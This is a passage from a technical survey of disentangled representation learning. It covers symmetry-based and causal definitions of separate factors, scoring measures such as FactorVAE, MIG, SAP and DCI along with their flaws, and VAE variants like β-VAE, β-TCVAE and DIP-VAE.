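Their definition uses group theory. A group is a set of transformations that includes one that does nothing, the reverse of each transformation, and the result of doing any two in sequence. A group G is the direct product G₁ × G₂ if each of its transformations is a unique combination of one from G₁ and one from G₂, and the order of the two does not matter. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, illustrate this with three tables, each holding a cube and a pyramid. The rearrangements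 of the cubes form one group and those of the pyramids form another, and the result is the same whichever a person does first. Quarter turns and mirror reflections of a square picture do not form a direct product, because turning and then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting and then turning.

Let w be a state of the world, and let f(w) be the code that the encoder computes from an image of that state. Suppose the group of transformations is a direct product G₁ × … × Gₙ. The code is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if:

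1. Each transformation g of the world has a corresponding transformation of the codes.
2. The encoding is equivariant, which means that f(g·w) = g·f(w). Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code.
3. The code splits into n blocks such that the transformations in Gᵢ change only block i.

It is linearly disentangled if, in addition, every transformation acts on the code as multiplication by a matrix.

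Higgins and colleagues worked this out for an object that moves on a grid and changes colour. Take a board with ten columns and ten rows, where a ball that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite one, and ten colours arranged in a circle. There are 1,000 states. The three subgroups are the sideways steps, the vertical steps and the colour steps, and the code is

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/10), e^(2πiy/10), e^(2πic/10))

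Each entry is a point on a circle, stored as a cosine and a sine, so the code has six numbers in three blocks. A step to the right turns the first point by 36° and leaves the other two unchanged. For a ball in column 3, the step moves the first point from 108° to 144°, where the encoder places a ball in column 4. For a ball in column 9, the point moves from 324° to 360°, which is the same as 0°, the angle for column 0. Since a turn is a matrix multiplication, the code is linearly disentangled.

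The plain code (x, y, c) is disentangled but not linearly, because a step adds 1 instead of multiplying the code by a matrix. Higgins and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on images of such a world, and it learned approximately this plain code but lost the wrap-around at the edges. Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, trained on sequences of images and the moves between them, and obtained the circular code for a ten-by-ten board. With a penalty on unnecessary rotations, up and down turned the code by 36° in one plane, and left and right did the same in another. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, found that most of the common methods based on variational autoencoders do not learn linearly disentangled codes. Their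 own method does, but the user must know the group in advance.

If we read them literally, the three conditions also allow a code that is zero for every image, since rotating zero gives zero. This is the useless constant code again, so we must also require different states to have different codes.

### Rotations in three dimensions

Under the symmetry definition, rotations about three axes do not count as separate factors of orientation. If an arrow points straight up, a 90° turn about the left–right axis can make it point towards you. A second 90° turn, about the axis that runs from you into the distance, then does nothing, because the arrow already lies along that axis. In the opposite order, the same two turns leave the arrow pointing to the side. Because the order matters, the group of rotations is not a direct product of rotations about the three axes.

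Higgins and colleagues conclude that no code can disentangle the three axes of rotation, and that orientation needs a single block of the code. Head pose therefore counts as one factor rather than three. Orientation can still be separate from colour, because turning an object and recolouring it give the same result in either order. Quessard and colleagues found this structure in images of a teapot that could turn about three axes in front of a background with five colours. Their method placed all the rotations in one block of three dimensions and kept the colour changes separate.

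In most other cases, the answer depends on the chosen decomposition. Position can be one block, with any axes inside it, or two blocks. Distance and angle also qualify as separate blocks if the transformations are moving outwards by a fixed percentage and turning about the centre. Higgins and colleagues likewise allow either RGB or hue inside the colour block.

Some decompositions meet the mathematical definition but are of no practical use. With ten columns, the group of sideways steps splits into two smaller groups. One is generated by moving five columns, which changes only whether the column number is odd or even, and the other by moving two columns, which changes only its remainder when divided by 5. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this kind of split with four positions, but that example fails because a cycle of four steps is not a product of smaller groups. Another decomposition takes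 "step right and change colour together" as one subgroup and "change colour alone" as the other. The matching code, made up of the column number x and the difference c − x, meets the definition even though its second number mixes position with colour.

Higgins and colleagues call such mixtures possible but unnatural. They assume that the world has a natural decomposition and leave finding it to future work, although they suspect that an agent could discover it by acting on things and observing what stays the same. Their definition is therefore useful for working out what follows from a choice of transformations, but not for choosing them.

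### Changing one thing from outside

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, define factors by what happens when somebody intervenes. In their model the factors G₁, …, G_K jointly produce the image. They may have common causes, but none of them causes another. Writing do(Gⱼ = g) for setting factor j to the value g from outside, this means

p(gᵢ | do(Gⱼ = g)) = p(gᵢ) for all i ≠ j

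Suter and colleagues mention a 3D printer that can produce certain shapes only in some colours. If it prints cubes only in red, and balls in red or blue, then any blue object must be a ball, so shape and colour are dependent. But painting a cube blue does not turn it into a ball, so shape and colour are separate factors under the causal definition, although they would fail the test of independence. The fork and the knife count as separate factors for the same reason.

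Correspondingly, intervening on one factor should not change the parts of the code that represent the others. A robot that grasps objects could then rely on the parts for shape and position even if someone repaints the objects. A factor may take up several coordinates, as when an angle is represented by its cosine and sine.

Schölkopf and colleagues use a broader definition in which one variable may cause another. They require independent mechanisms, meaning that the process that sets one variable can change without changing the processes that set the others. Independent factors are the special case in which no variable causes any other. Wang and colleagues describe a scene with a lamp, a pendulum and the pendulum's shadow. The shadow depends on the other two, so it could not be a factor under Suter and colleagues' definition, but it can be a variable in a causal model. A later section covers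 codes for such dependent factors.

The causal and symmetry definitions can disagree about orientation. If an object is mounted inside three nested rings, each with its own motor, each ring's angle can be set without changing the other two. The angles are then three separate causes of the image, and so three factors under the causal definition. But turning the object about different fixed axes gives a result that depends on the order of the turns, so orientation is a single factor under the symmetry definition. In some positions, two of the rings turn the object about the same axis, and then no encoder can recover all three angles from an image.

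The list of factors depends on the available interventions. The natural factors for a load's position are x and y if the crane runs on rails, but angle and distance if it is a tower crane, which swings its arm and slides a trolley along it. Similarly, a screen controls color through separate red, green and blue lights, while a photo editor may have sliders for hue, saturation and brightness.

### Data, task or observer

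The best argument that data can settle the list comes from comparing datasets. Schölkopf and colleagues consider the altitude A and average temperature T of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. One can write their joint distribution in two ways:

P(A) P(T | A) or P(T) P(A | T)

The two countries have stations at different altitudes, so P(A) differs. But the physics that makes high places cold is the same, so P(T | A) should be nearly identical. If the joint distribution is instead factored as P(T)P(A | T), both terms will generally change, so P(A)P(T | A) is better for reasons unrelated to human taste. Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this, hypothesising that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal mechanisms. However, a single dataset from Austria could not have revealed the difference, and they acknowledge that which variables can be extracted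 depends on the shifts and interventions in the data.

The argument for letting the task decide which factors count is that a list of factors can be correct and still have the wrong level of detail. Higgins and colleagues note that finding a forest does not require representing each tree. Wang and colleagues say that methods that represent each factor with one or a few numbers mostly work on simple synthetic images, while applications to real images usually separate a few broad blocks, such as identity and pose.

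Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, prove a theorem about the role of the task. Their example is an object with mass m and charge q. One experiment measures its weight, mg, another measures the force on it in an electric field, qE, and a third does both. They look for a minimal code, in which each experiment's result determines exactly the coordinates that the experiment uses.

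The code (m, q) is minimal, and so is (m², 2q), which only rescales it. The code (m, m + q) is not, because predicting the electric force would take both coordinates, and a single measured force cannot determine two numbers. If all three options are available, every minimal code separates mass from charge. If nobody can measure the electric force without also measuring the weight, (m, m + q) becomes minimal too, because the combined experiment uses both coordinates anyway. Charge then no longer needs its own coordinate, even though the object has not changed.

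This result is exact, but it concerns deterministic outcomes and a known set of experiments. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues give only a heuristic argument, supported by simulations, that their neural network learns minimal codes.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) gives the third answer, that what counts as a separate factor depends on the observer. If separation is meant to let a person read or edit a code, the parts have to match that person's concepts. A portrait editor's slider that added 10% more hair and made the light slightly warmer would be hard to use, even if that direction were statistically independent of all the others. The observer's vocabulary also affects how we score experiments. Hu and colleagues found that one part of their code held both skin colour and hairstyle, which counted as a fault because people have separate words for the two.

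The number of factors needed to describe hair depends on the purpose. A hairdresser would want separate controls for length, colour and curl, while someone designing a face recogniser may want one block for hair so as to ignore it. The longer list also conflicts with Zhang and Sugiyama's assumption that every combination of factor values is possible and that different combinations produce different images. A bald head with "blond, curly" hair looks the same as a bald head with "black, straight" hair. Hair colour is a factor only when there is hair, so hair does not fit neatly into a fixed list of independent factors.

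Data, tasks and observers mostly determine different parts of what counts as a separate factor. Experiments can rule out a code that mixes charge with mass, but they won't determine whether hair should have one block or four, since both may be compatible with every change one can make to a head. Whoever will use the code has to make that choice.

### Decomposition

Emile Mathieu and colleagues call disentanglement "itself a subjective choice" and propose a more general goal, decomposition, in which the user decides what structure the code should have. The user sets this structure through the prior p(z) of a variational autoencoder. It could be, for example, independent coordinates, clusters, a hierarchy, or a code with most entries near zero.

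Decomposition has two requirements. The codes of the whole dataset, taken together, should follow the prior. The codes of different images should also overlap to a suitable degree. An encoder that adds almost no noise can give every image its own isolated point, so that the code works like a lookup table and nearby points need not describe similar images. With too much noise, the code says little about which image produced it. The training objective has a separate weight for each requirement, and the networks maximise

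E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − α D(q(z), p(z))

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and D measures its distance from the prior. Raising β mainly increases the overlap, while raising α brings q(z) closer to the prior. In an experiment with a prior made of four clusters, a very large β made q(z) match the prior less well, because each image's code spread out until the clusters blurred together.

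The choice of prior matters even for ordinary disentanglement. The standard Gaussian prior is the same in every direction, and Emile Mathieu and colleagues prove that, with this prior, rotating the whole code leaves the objective with α = 0 unchanged. The objective therefore does not directly favor x and y over any other pair of axes. Giving the coordinates different variances removes this symmetry, and it improved disentanglement scores on simple 2D shapes at the same reconstruction error, though the scores varied widely between training runs.

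A sparse prior suits factors that apply only to some images, such as hair colour, because a code whose factors are always active has to assign each factor a value for every image. Emile Mathieu and colleagues trained a model on small pictures of clothing, using a prior that favours codes with most coordinates close to zero for any one picture. The model came to use largely different coordinates for trousers, dresses and shirts. One coordinate controlled the gap between trouser legs, which shirts don't have, and another controlled the width of a dress at the collar.

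The framework is more flexible than the definitions above, but its guarantees are weaker. Emile Mathieu and colleagues deliberately define it without any "true" factors, so a code can meet both requirements without matching anything a person would name. A match with the prior is also weak evidence about content, as the style codes of Bach and colleagues showed. The overlap requirement should help, since noise forces neighbouring codes to describe similar images. But the right amount of overlap depends on the data, and Mathieu and colleagues had no general way to measure it.

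## Measuring how well a code is separated

Once someone has chosen the factors, they can score how well a code separates them. Eastwood and Williams (2018) argued in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* that this takes more than one number, because a code can fail in different ways. They use three properties: modularity, which means that each coordinate holds at most one factor; completeness, which means that each factor sits in a single coordinate; and informativeness. They call modularity "disentanglement". Modularity and informativeness match two of Zhang and Sugiyama's properties, though Zhang and Sugiyama call an informative code "explicit".

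A code for the coloured ball can have any two of these properties without the third. If it stores hue as a cosine and a sine, it is modular and informative but not complete. If it packs position and colour into the digits of one long number, it is complete and informative but not modular. If it keeps only the horizontal position, it is modular and complete but not informative, because it omits the other factors.

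*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field's measures, argues that modularity matters more in practice than completeness. A speaker's voice, for example, has many components that even speech experts cannot list, so there is little point in requiring it to fit in one coordinate.

All the standard scores need known factors, so researchers compute them mostly on synthetic images, where the program that generates the images sets the factors. Without known factors, the usual check is to change one coordinate of the code at a time and look at the decoded images. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) considered this too slow and subjective for comparing methods.

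Carbonneau and colleagues sort disentanglement scores into three families. Intervention-based scores measure which coordinates stay constant when a factor is held fixed. Information-based scores estimate the mutual information between each coordinate and each factor. Predictor-based scores measure which coordinates a model uses after it is trained to predict the factors from the code.

### The FactorVAE score

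If a coordinate holds only the ball's colour, it should be constant across images of balls of one colour. Kim and Mnih built an intervention-based score on this idea, now usually called the FactorVAE score after the model in the same paper. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) lays out the procedure in detail:

1. Choose one of the K factors at random, call it k, and fix its value. Draw a batch of 100 or 200 images that share this value and vary at random in everything else.
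2. Encode the images and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
3. Find the coordinate d that varies least within the batch. The pair (d, k) counts as one vote.
4. Collect about 800 votes, and let C(d) be the factor that received the most votes for coordinate d.
5. Draw N new batches and count how often C(d) is the factor that was actually fixed:

score = (1/N) Σₙ 1[C(dₙ) = kₙ]

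The bracket equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives a score of 1/K. Kim and Mnih defined the score as an error rate, but later papers report accuracy.

"Disentangling by Factorising" introduced the FactorVAE score to replace an earlier score, in which a linear classifier predicted the fixed factor from the differences between pairs of codes. One of the paper's models encoded the position and size of simple shapes and ignored orientation, but still scored 100% on the earlier measure. The classifier could predict "orientation" whenever none of the three useful coordinates stayed constant. That model's FactorVAE score would be about 75%, since each coordinate's votes go mostly to the factor it encodes and every batch with fixed orientation counts as an error.

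However, the new score can be perfect even when coordinates mix factors. Suppose each coordinate is 0.7 times its own factor plus 0.3 times a neighbouring one, and all factors have equal variance. Fixing a factor removes 84% of the variance of its own coordinate and 16% of the variance of the other coordinate that contains it. Its own coordinate still varies least, so the score is perfect. Carbonneau and colleagues found this weakness throughout the intervention-based family of scores. The older classifier score stayed perfect even when every coordinate was an equal mixture of two factors.

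### MIG and SAP

The mutual information gap, or MIG, comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each factor yₖ, one finds the coordinate with the most information about it and subtracts the information in the runner-up:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; yₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; yₖ)] / H(yₖ)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the most and second-most informative coordinates for that factor. Dividing by the entropy keeps the result between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues subtract the second coordinate's score to penalise codes that duplicate a factor or rotate the axes. For example, if x and y are independent and uniformly distributed over the same range, both coordinates of the code (x + y, x − y) are equally informative about x, so the gap is zero.

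The SAP score (separated attribute predictability), from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), takes the same kind of gap between prediction scores:

SAP = (1/K) Σₖ [S₍₁₎ₖ − S₍₂₎ₖ]

For a continuous factor, S is the R² of a linear regression on one coordinate, which is the share of the factor's variance that the coordinate explains. For a categorical factor, S is a classification accuracy. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) considers MIG better in theory because SAP cannot capture non-linear relationships. But MIG relies on mutual information, which is hard to estimate. Most implementations sort the values into bins and count how often they occur together, and Carbonneau and colleagues found that the choice of bins affects the result.

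### The DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams train a separate regressor to predict each factor from the whole code. Each regressor is either a lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The number Rⱼₖ measures how important coordinate j is in predicting factor k. In a lasso it is the size of the coordinate's weight, and in a forest it is the share of splits that use the coordinate.

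For disentanglement (D), one divides each coordinate's importances by their sum, which gives shares Pⱼₖ over the K factors:

Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ Pⱼₖ log_K Pⱼₖ

A coordinate that matters for only one factor has a score of 1, and one that matters equally for all factors has a score of 0. The overall score is the average of the coordinate scores Dⱼ, weighted by each coordinate's share of the total importance, so unused coordinates barely affect it.

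For completeness (C), one normalises over the m coordinates instead. With Qⱼₖ as coordinate j's share of the importance for factor k,

Cₖ = 1 + Σⱼ Qⱼₖ log_m Qⱼₖ

Informativeness (I) is the regressors' prediction error, for which lower is better.

Keeping the scores separate leaves open how to rank models. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* raises the question of how to compare two models when one has better disentanglement and the other better completeness. The answer depends on what the code is for.

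### A worked example

Suppose there are two factors, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. A code has three coordinates with the following mutual information, in bits:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coordinate 3 | 0 | 0.45 |

For a, the gap is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. For b, it is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. MIG is the average, 0.475.

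The same table can also serve as the importances for DCI. Every coordinate has all its importance on one factor, so every Dⱼ is 1 and the disentanglement score is 1.

The two scores disagree because MIG compares coordinates for each factor, while DCI disentanglement compares factors for each coordinate. MIG is low because b is split between two coordinates, and DCI disentanglement is high because no coordinate mixes a with b. The DCI framework records the split in its completeness score, which is 1 for a and 0.37 for b. The low MIG is a problem for someone who wants to control b with a single coordinate, but not for someone who wants to remove b, since deleting coordinates 2 and 3 leaves a untouched.

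The scores can also disagree in the other direction. If coordinate 1 takes four values, one for each combination of a and b, and the other coordinates are empty, MIG is 1 and DCI disentanglement is 0. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) reports both scores for this reason. *FAVAE* (2019) notes the same problem with simulated reaching movements, where MIG can become large when one coordinate holds both the goal of a movement and the direction and degree of its curve.

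The table also doesn't show how much coordinates 2 and 3 together hold about b. It could be anything from 0.5 bits to the full 1 bit, depending on how much they repeat or complement each other. No score based only on pairs of one coordinate and one factor can distinguish these cases.

### Leakage and the capacity of the probe

Pairwise scores can miss leakage completely. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) give the example of a binary factor that has its own coordinate but also equals 1 exactly when two other coordinates differ. Neither of those two coordinates alone carries any information about the factor, but together they determine it.

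To detect such cases, they take out the coordinate that best represents a factor and train a probe with a hidden layer of 256 units on all the others. The result is the drop in accuracy compared with a probe on the whole code:

knockout = accuracy(all coordinates) − accuracy(all but the chosen one)

A large drop means the chosen coordinate held information the others lack. A code with no information would pass the usual leakage test on two-part codes, and the comparison with the whole code also fixes this weakness.

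Mahon and colleagues applied the test to a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a heavier KL penalty. On 3D Shapes, a set of rendered scenes, the probe on the whole code reached 99.8% accuracy, and removing the chosen coordinate lowered accuracy by only 8 points on average. On dSprites, a set of simple 2D shapes, the probe's average accuracy depended strongly on its capacity. Accuracy was 24.8% using one coordinate alone, after correction for guessing, 46.2% with a linear probe on the whole code, and 89.4% with the probe that had a hidden layer.

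They interpret such gaps as evidence that factors are entangled across coordinates. That is probably partly true, but a modular code can also produce a gap. For example, if the shape's orientation has two coordinates of its own, a cosine and a sine, neither alone is enough to determine the angle, and a linear probe will do poorly at picking out one of forty angles.

The probe's capacity can even change which model comes out ahead. Eastwood and Williams trained several models on images of a teapot with varying pose and colour, and measured the error in predicting the factors:

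| Model | Error with lasso | Error with random forest |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN, a generative adversarial network with an interpretable code, did best of the three with the linear regressor and worst with the forest. The factors were easier to read from its code, but the code held somewhat less information about them. The disentanglement score also depended on the regressor, rising from 0.66 to 0.90 for the β-VAE.

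A weak probe measures how accessible a factor is, while a strong one comes closer to measuring whether the information is there. But a strong probe can also overfit. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that this happens with a badly tuned random forest, making informativeness look too high and the other two properties look too low.

### Swap tests

Researchers can also score swapped images instead of inspecting grids by eye. They train a classifier on real images and use it to check whether each output has the intended label, much as Bach and colleagues did with their swapped digits.

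A full test should also check that everything else came from the other image. In the example from Szabó and colleagues, where the car angles are mirrored, a classifier would find the right car in every swapped image. Only a second network, trained to estimate the viewpoint, would reveal the error. Both networks can make mistakes on swapped images that look unlike their training data, so a poor result may reflect bad image quality as well as bad separation.

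### Tests on codes built by hand

It is hard to judge a score on a trained network, because nobody knows how well separated the code really is. Carbonneau and colleagues instead wrote down codes with known properties and computed 13 measures on them. Several measures failed simple cases:

- For pure noise, the DCI disentanglement and completeness scores were above 0.3 when computed with a lasso. The lasso still assigns a few weights by accident, and these look like a neat match between coordinates and factors.
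- When each factor had two identical copies in the code, the lasso ignored one of them and so gave perfect completeness. A random forest gave 0.7, and 0.4 for four copies. MIG was 0 in both cases, because it looks only at the top two coordinates.
- When each coordinate was a steep but one-to-one function of its factor, most values fell into a few bins. MIG and other scores that rely on bins then dropped, although the code was still perfectly separated.

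The choice of measure also affects which model a researcher selects. Carbonneau and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 36 settings on each of two image datasets and ranked the results by each measure. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs were nearly opposite. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) also reports disagreements between measures in a study of more than 14,000 models.

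Carbonneau and colleagues consider DCI with a random forest the best measure overall, although it was by far the slowest and needs careful tuning. They recommend reporting each property and each factor separately. In the worked example, reporting only the average of 0.475 would hide the fact that one factor scored 0.9 and the other 0.05.

MIG can also fall when a code improves. In another example by Mahon and colleagues, one coordinate predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy, and a second coordinate is noise. With two equally common colours and shapes, 75% accuracy corresponds to 0.19 bits, so MIG is 0.19. If the second coordinate comes to predict shape with 70% accuracy, or 0.12 bits, the code is closer to having one coordinate per factor. But the gap between the two coordinates for shape shrinks to 0.07, and MIG falls to 0.13. This happens because, under MIG, one coordinate can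 be the best match for several factors. Mahon and colleagues instead assign each factor a different coordinate, choosing the assignment with the most total information.

### Recent critiques and new measures

The older scores are still in use. *Decafs* (2026), for example, reports the FactorVAE score, DCI, SAP and MIG. Research on whether factors are recoverable in principle tends to use different scores. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 such papers and found that 25 used the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, while only two used DCI and none used MIG. MCC pairs each factor with a different coordinate so that the average correlation is as high as possible.

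Joshi and colleagues also tested the measures on codes built by hand, and every measure failed in at least one common setting. MCC was 1.0 even when the code kept only one of ten factors, because it scores only the pairs it can match. When every coordinate mixed all the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten, even though the longer code was no better separated. They found further problems when the factors are correlated, which a later section covers.

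MCC can also be high by chance. For a random code with m coordinates and n samples, Joshi and colleagues derive an expected score of at least roughly √(2 ln m / n). This is 0.13 for 64 coordinates and 500 samples, but in one simulation with half as many coordinates as samples, noise scored 0.83. They recommend computing every measure on a random code of the same size and reporting that result alongside the real one. This takes little computation and would also have shown that the lasso's scores were inflated.

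They also tested T-MEX, a 2025 measure of how selectively each coordinate responds to interventions on the factors. It partly met two of their four requirements and failed the other two.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) proposes a measure for two factors x and y that uses derivatives of the code f:

factorization = 1 − |f_x · f_y| / (‖f_x‖² + ‖f_y‖²)

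Here f_x is the direction in which the code moves when only x changes, and f_y is the same for y. The score is 1 when the two directions are at right angles and 0.5 when x and y have exactly the same effect on the code. The scale is misleading because the score cannot fall below 0.5.

It also gives a perfect score to the code (x + y, x − y), which MIG scores as zero. Carbonneau and colleagues would probably see this as an advantage, since they argue that a good measure should still score a separated code highly after its axes are rotated. The measure suits users who can search for the right directions in the code, but not those who need each coordinate to have its own meaning.

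## Pushing the coordinates of a code towards independence without labels

Researchers have also tried to learn separated codes from images alone. Most of their methods change the loss of a variational autoencoder so that the coordinates of the code depend less on one another, in the hope that each factor of variation will then have its own coordinate.

### The β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term of the loss by a constant β, usually greater than 1:

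loss(x) = E[−log p(x|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

They derived this by requiring the networks to reconstruct the images as well as possible while keeping the KL term below some limit. To enforce the limit, each nat of the KL term adds β to the loss. In the earlier example, a coordinate that encoded the angle of a head with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 added about 3.8 to the loss. With β = 4 it adds about 15. The encoder can reduce this to about 9 by adding more noise, with σ = 0.5, or to zero by encoding nothing in the coordinate.

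A tight budget also affects how the encoder arranges its codes. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe each coordinate as a noisy channel. When noise makes the decoder confuse two neighbouring codes, the error is smallest if their images look alike, so similar images should end up close together. They trained models on pictures of a single blurred spot. A plain VAE spread the spot's position over four coordinates, and in some places a tiny change in the code made the spot jump. With β = 150, the model used two coordinates and the spot moved smoothly as the code changed.

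To test their method, Higgins and colleagues created dSprites, the set of 737,280 images of simple 2D shapes. On their own classifier score, a β-VAE with β = 4 reached 99.2%, compared with 61.6% for a plain VAE. However, principal component analysis, a linear method, scored 84.9%. A linear method is unlikely to separate these factors better than a plain VAE does, and Kim and Mnih later set out to replace this flawed score.

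A higher β makes reconstruction worse. Images become blurry, and factors that change only a few pixels can disappear from the code. Higgins and colleagues found that separation first improves and then declines as β rises. They used β = 5 for chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They suggested choosing β with labels for some of the factors, or by looking at decoded images, so this choice still requires some human judgement about the factors.

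### Three parts of the KL term

Chen and colleagues explained the trade-off by splitting the KL term. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and q(zⱼ) the distribution of coordinate j alone. For any image and code,

log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / ∏ q(zⱼ)] + Σ log [q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ)]

because the added quantities cancel and the prior is a product over coordinates. Averaging over images and codes gives

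E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first term is the information the code carries about the image. The second is the total correlation, which measures the dependence among the coordinates and is zero exactly when they are independent. The third is the mismatch between each coordinate and its prior.

For two Gaussian coordinates with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is zero when ρ = 0 and about 0.51 nats when ρ = 0.8. If each coordinate on its own is a standard Gaussian, the third term is zero, so in the second case the 0.51 nats are the entire mismatch between the codes and the prior.

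Uncorrelated coordinates can still be dependent if their joint distribution is not Gaussian. In the earlier example of a ball on a round board, x and y have zero correlation, but their total correlation is ln π − 1, or about 0.14 nats.

A β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β, including the information term, although the decoder needs that information to reconstruct the image. Chen and colleagues argued that the β-VAE works because it penalizes the total correlation. Kim and Mnih independently reached a similar view, and both groups proposed a heavier penalty on the total correlation alone.

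### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds γ times the total correlation to the ordinary VAE loss. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies the total correlation inside the loss by β and leaves the other two terms unchanged. Since the ordinary loss already contains the total correlation once, the two objectives are the same when γ = β − 1, as *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) points out. The models differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is too slow to compute exactly during training because q(z) is a mixture with one component for every image in the dataset.

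FactorVAE uses an adversary. It encodes a batch of images and then shuffles each coordinate separately across the batch, so that a shuffled code might take its first number from one image and its second from another. Shuffling destroys the dependence between coordinates but keeps the distribution of each one. A discriminator D learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and the estimate is

total correlation ≈ E[log (D(z) / (1 − D(z)))]

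where the average is over real codes. In the example with ρ = 0.8, the best possible discriminator would give the code (1, 1) a 72% chance of being real and the code (1, −1) a 3% chance. With independent coordinates it could only guess, and the estimate would be zero.

Adversarial training is often unstable on images, but Kim and Mnih found it stable on codes of ten numbers, with batches of 64. Their discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the discriminator's gradients were useful.

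β-TCVAE needs no second network. It draws a code from each of the M images in a batch and computes how likely that code is under the encoder's distribution for every image in the batch. With N images in the dataset, the estimate for the code zᵢ is

log q(zᵢ) ≈ log [(1 / NM) Σ q(zᵢ | xⱼ)]

and the same calculation works for each coordinate. This estimate of log q(z) is too low on average, but it adds no settings to tune.

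Both papers reported a better trade-off than the β-VAE's. On dSprites, Kim and Mnih's best average FactorVAE score was about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for a β-VAE with nearly the same reconstruction error. On 3D Shapes, the two methods reached similar top scores, but FactorVAE had slightly lower reconstruction error. Neither method reliably separated shape from the other factors on either dataset.

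Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG of the methods they compared, although runs below the median could still score poorly. On images of chairs, it learned coordinates for the material and for the rotation of swivel legs, which their β-VAE did not. On photographs of celebrities, it learned 15 attributes, but moustaches and glasses shared a coordinate.

The two papers disagree about FactorVAE. Chen and colleagues found that it did worse than the β-VAE on dSprites, which they attributed to using fully connected layers where Kim and Mnih had used convolutions. This suggests that the architecture can matter as much as the penalty. Chen and colleagues also found that removing the penalty on information entirely made no significant difference to β-TCVAE. The ordinary weight on that term therefore does little harm, which complicates the usual explanation of why β-TCVAE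 beats the β-VAE.

A low total correlation is also easy to achieve with a useless code. Kim and Mnih note that total correlation is zero if the encoder outputs the prior for every image, or if every coordinate but one is pure noise. A low value is therefore meaningful only when reconstruction is also good.

### DIP-VAE, AnnealedVAE and InfoGAN

DIP-VAE, from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, aims at the second and third terms together by pulling q(z) towards the prior. To avoid an adversary, it matches only the covariance, and adds to the VAE loss

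λ₁ Σ (Cᵢⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²

where C is a covariance matrix estimated from the current batch and the first sum runs over pairs of different coordinates. For two coordinates with unit variance and correlation 0.8, the penalty is 1.28 λ₁. For the ball on the round board it would be zero once the coordinates have unit variance, even though they are dependent.

DIP-VAE has two versions. DIP-VAE-I uses the covariance of the means μ(x), which forces every coordinate to vary from image to image. If there are more coordinates than factors, this may split a factor across several coordinates. DIP-VAE-II uses the covariance of the sampled codes, noise included, so an unneeded coordinate can meet the target with noise alone. This version is still used as a benchmark. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) ran it on seven datasets,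 including tables of wine measurements and gene-expression data, with λ₁ ranging from 0.01 to 5 depending on the dataset.

Burgess and colleagues kept the KL term whole but let its budget grow during training. Their method, later called AnnealedVAE, minimises

E[−log p(x|z)] + γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

with γ = 1,000. The target C starts at zero and rises to 25 nats for dSprites, or 50 for photographs of celebrities. The idea is that the network first spends its small budget on the factor that improves the images most, and turns to the next factor once extra precision on the first no longer pays.

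They tested this idea on a simplified model that received the true factors and had only to set how precisely it transmitted each one. Below 5 nats it transmitted only position. Its images also had the right size at 7.3 nats, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8. These figures include more than information about the image. Picking out one of 737,280 images takes at most 13.5 nats, so at least 10 of the 23.8 nats must come from the mismatch between the codes and the prior.

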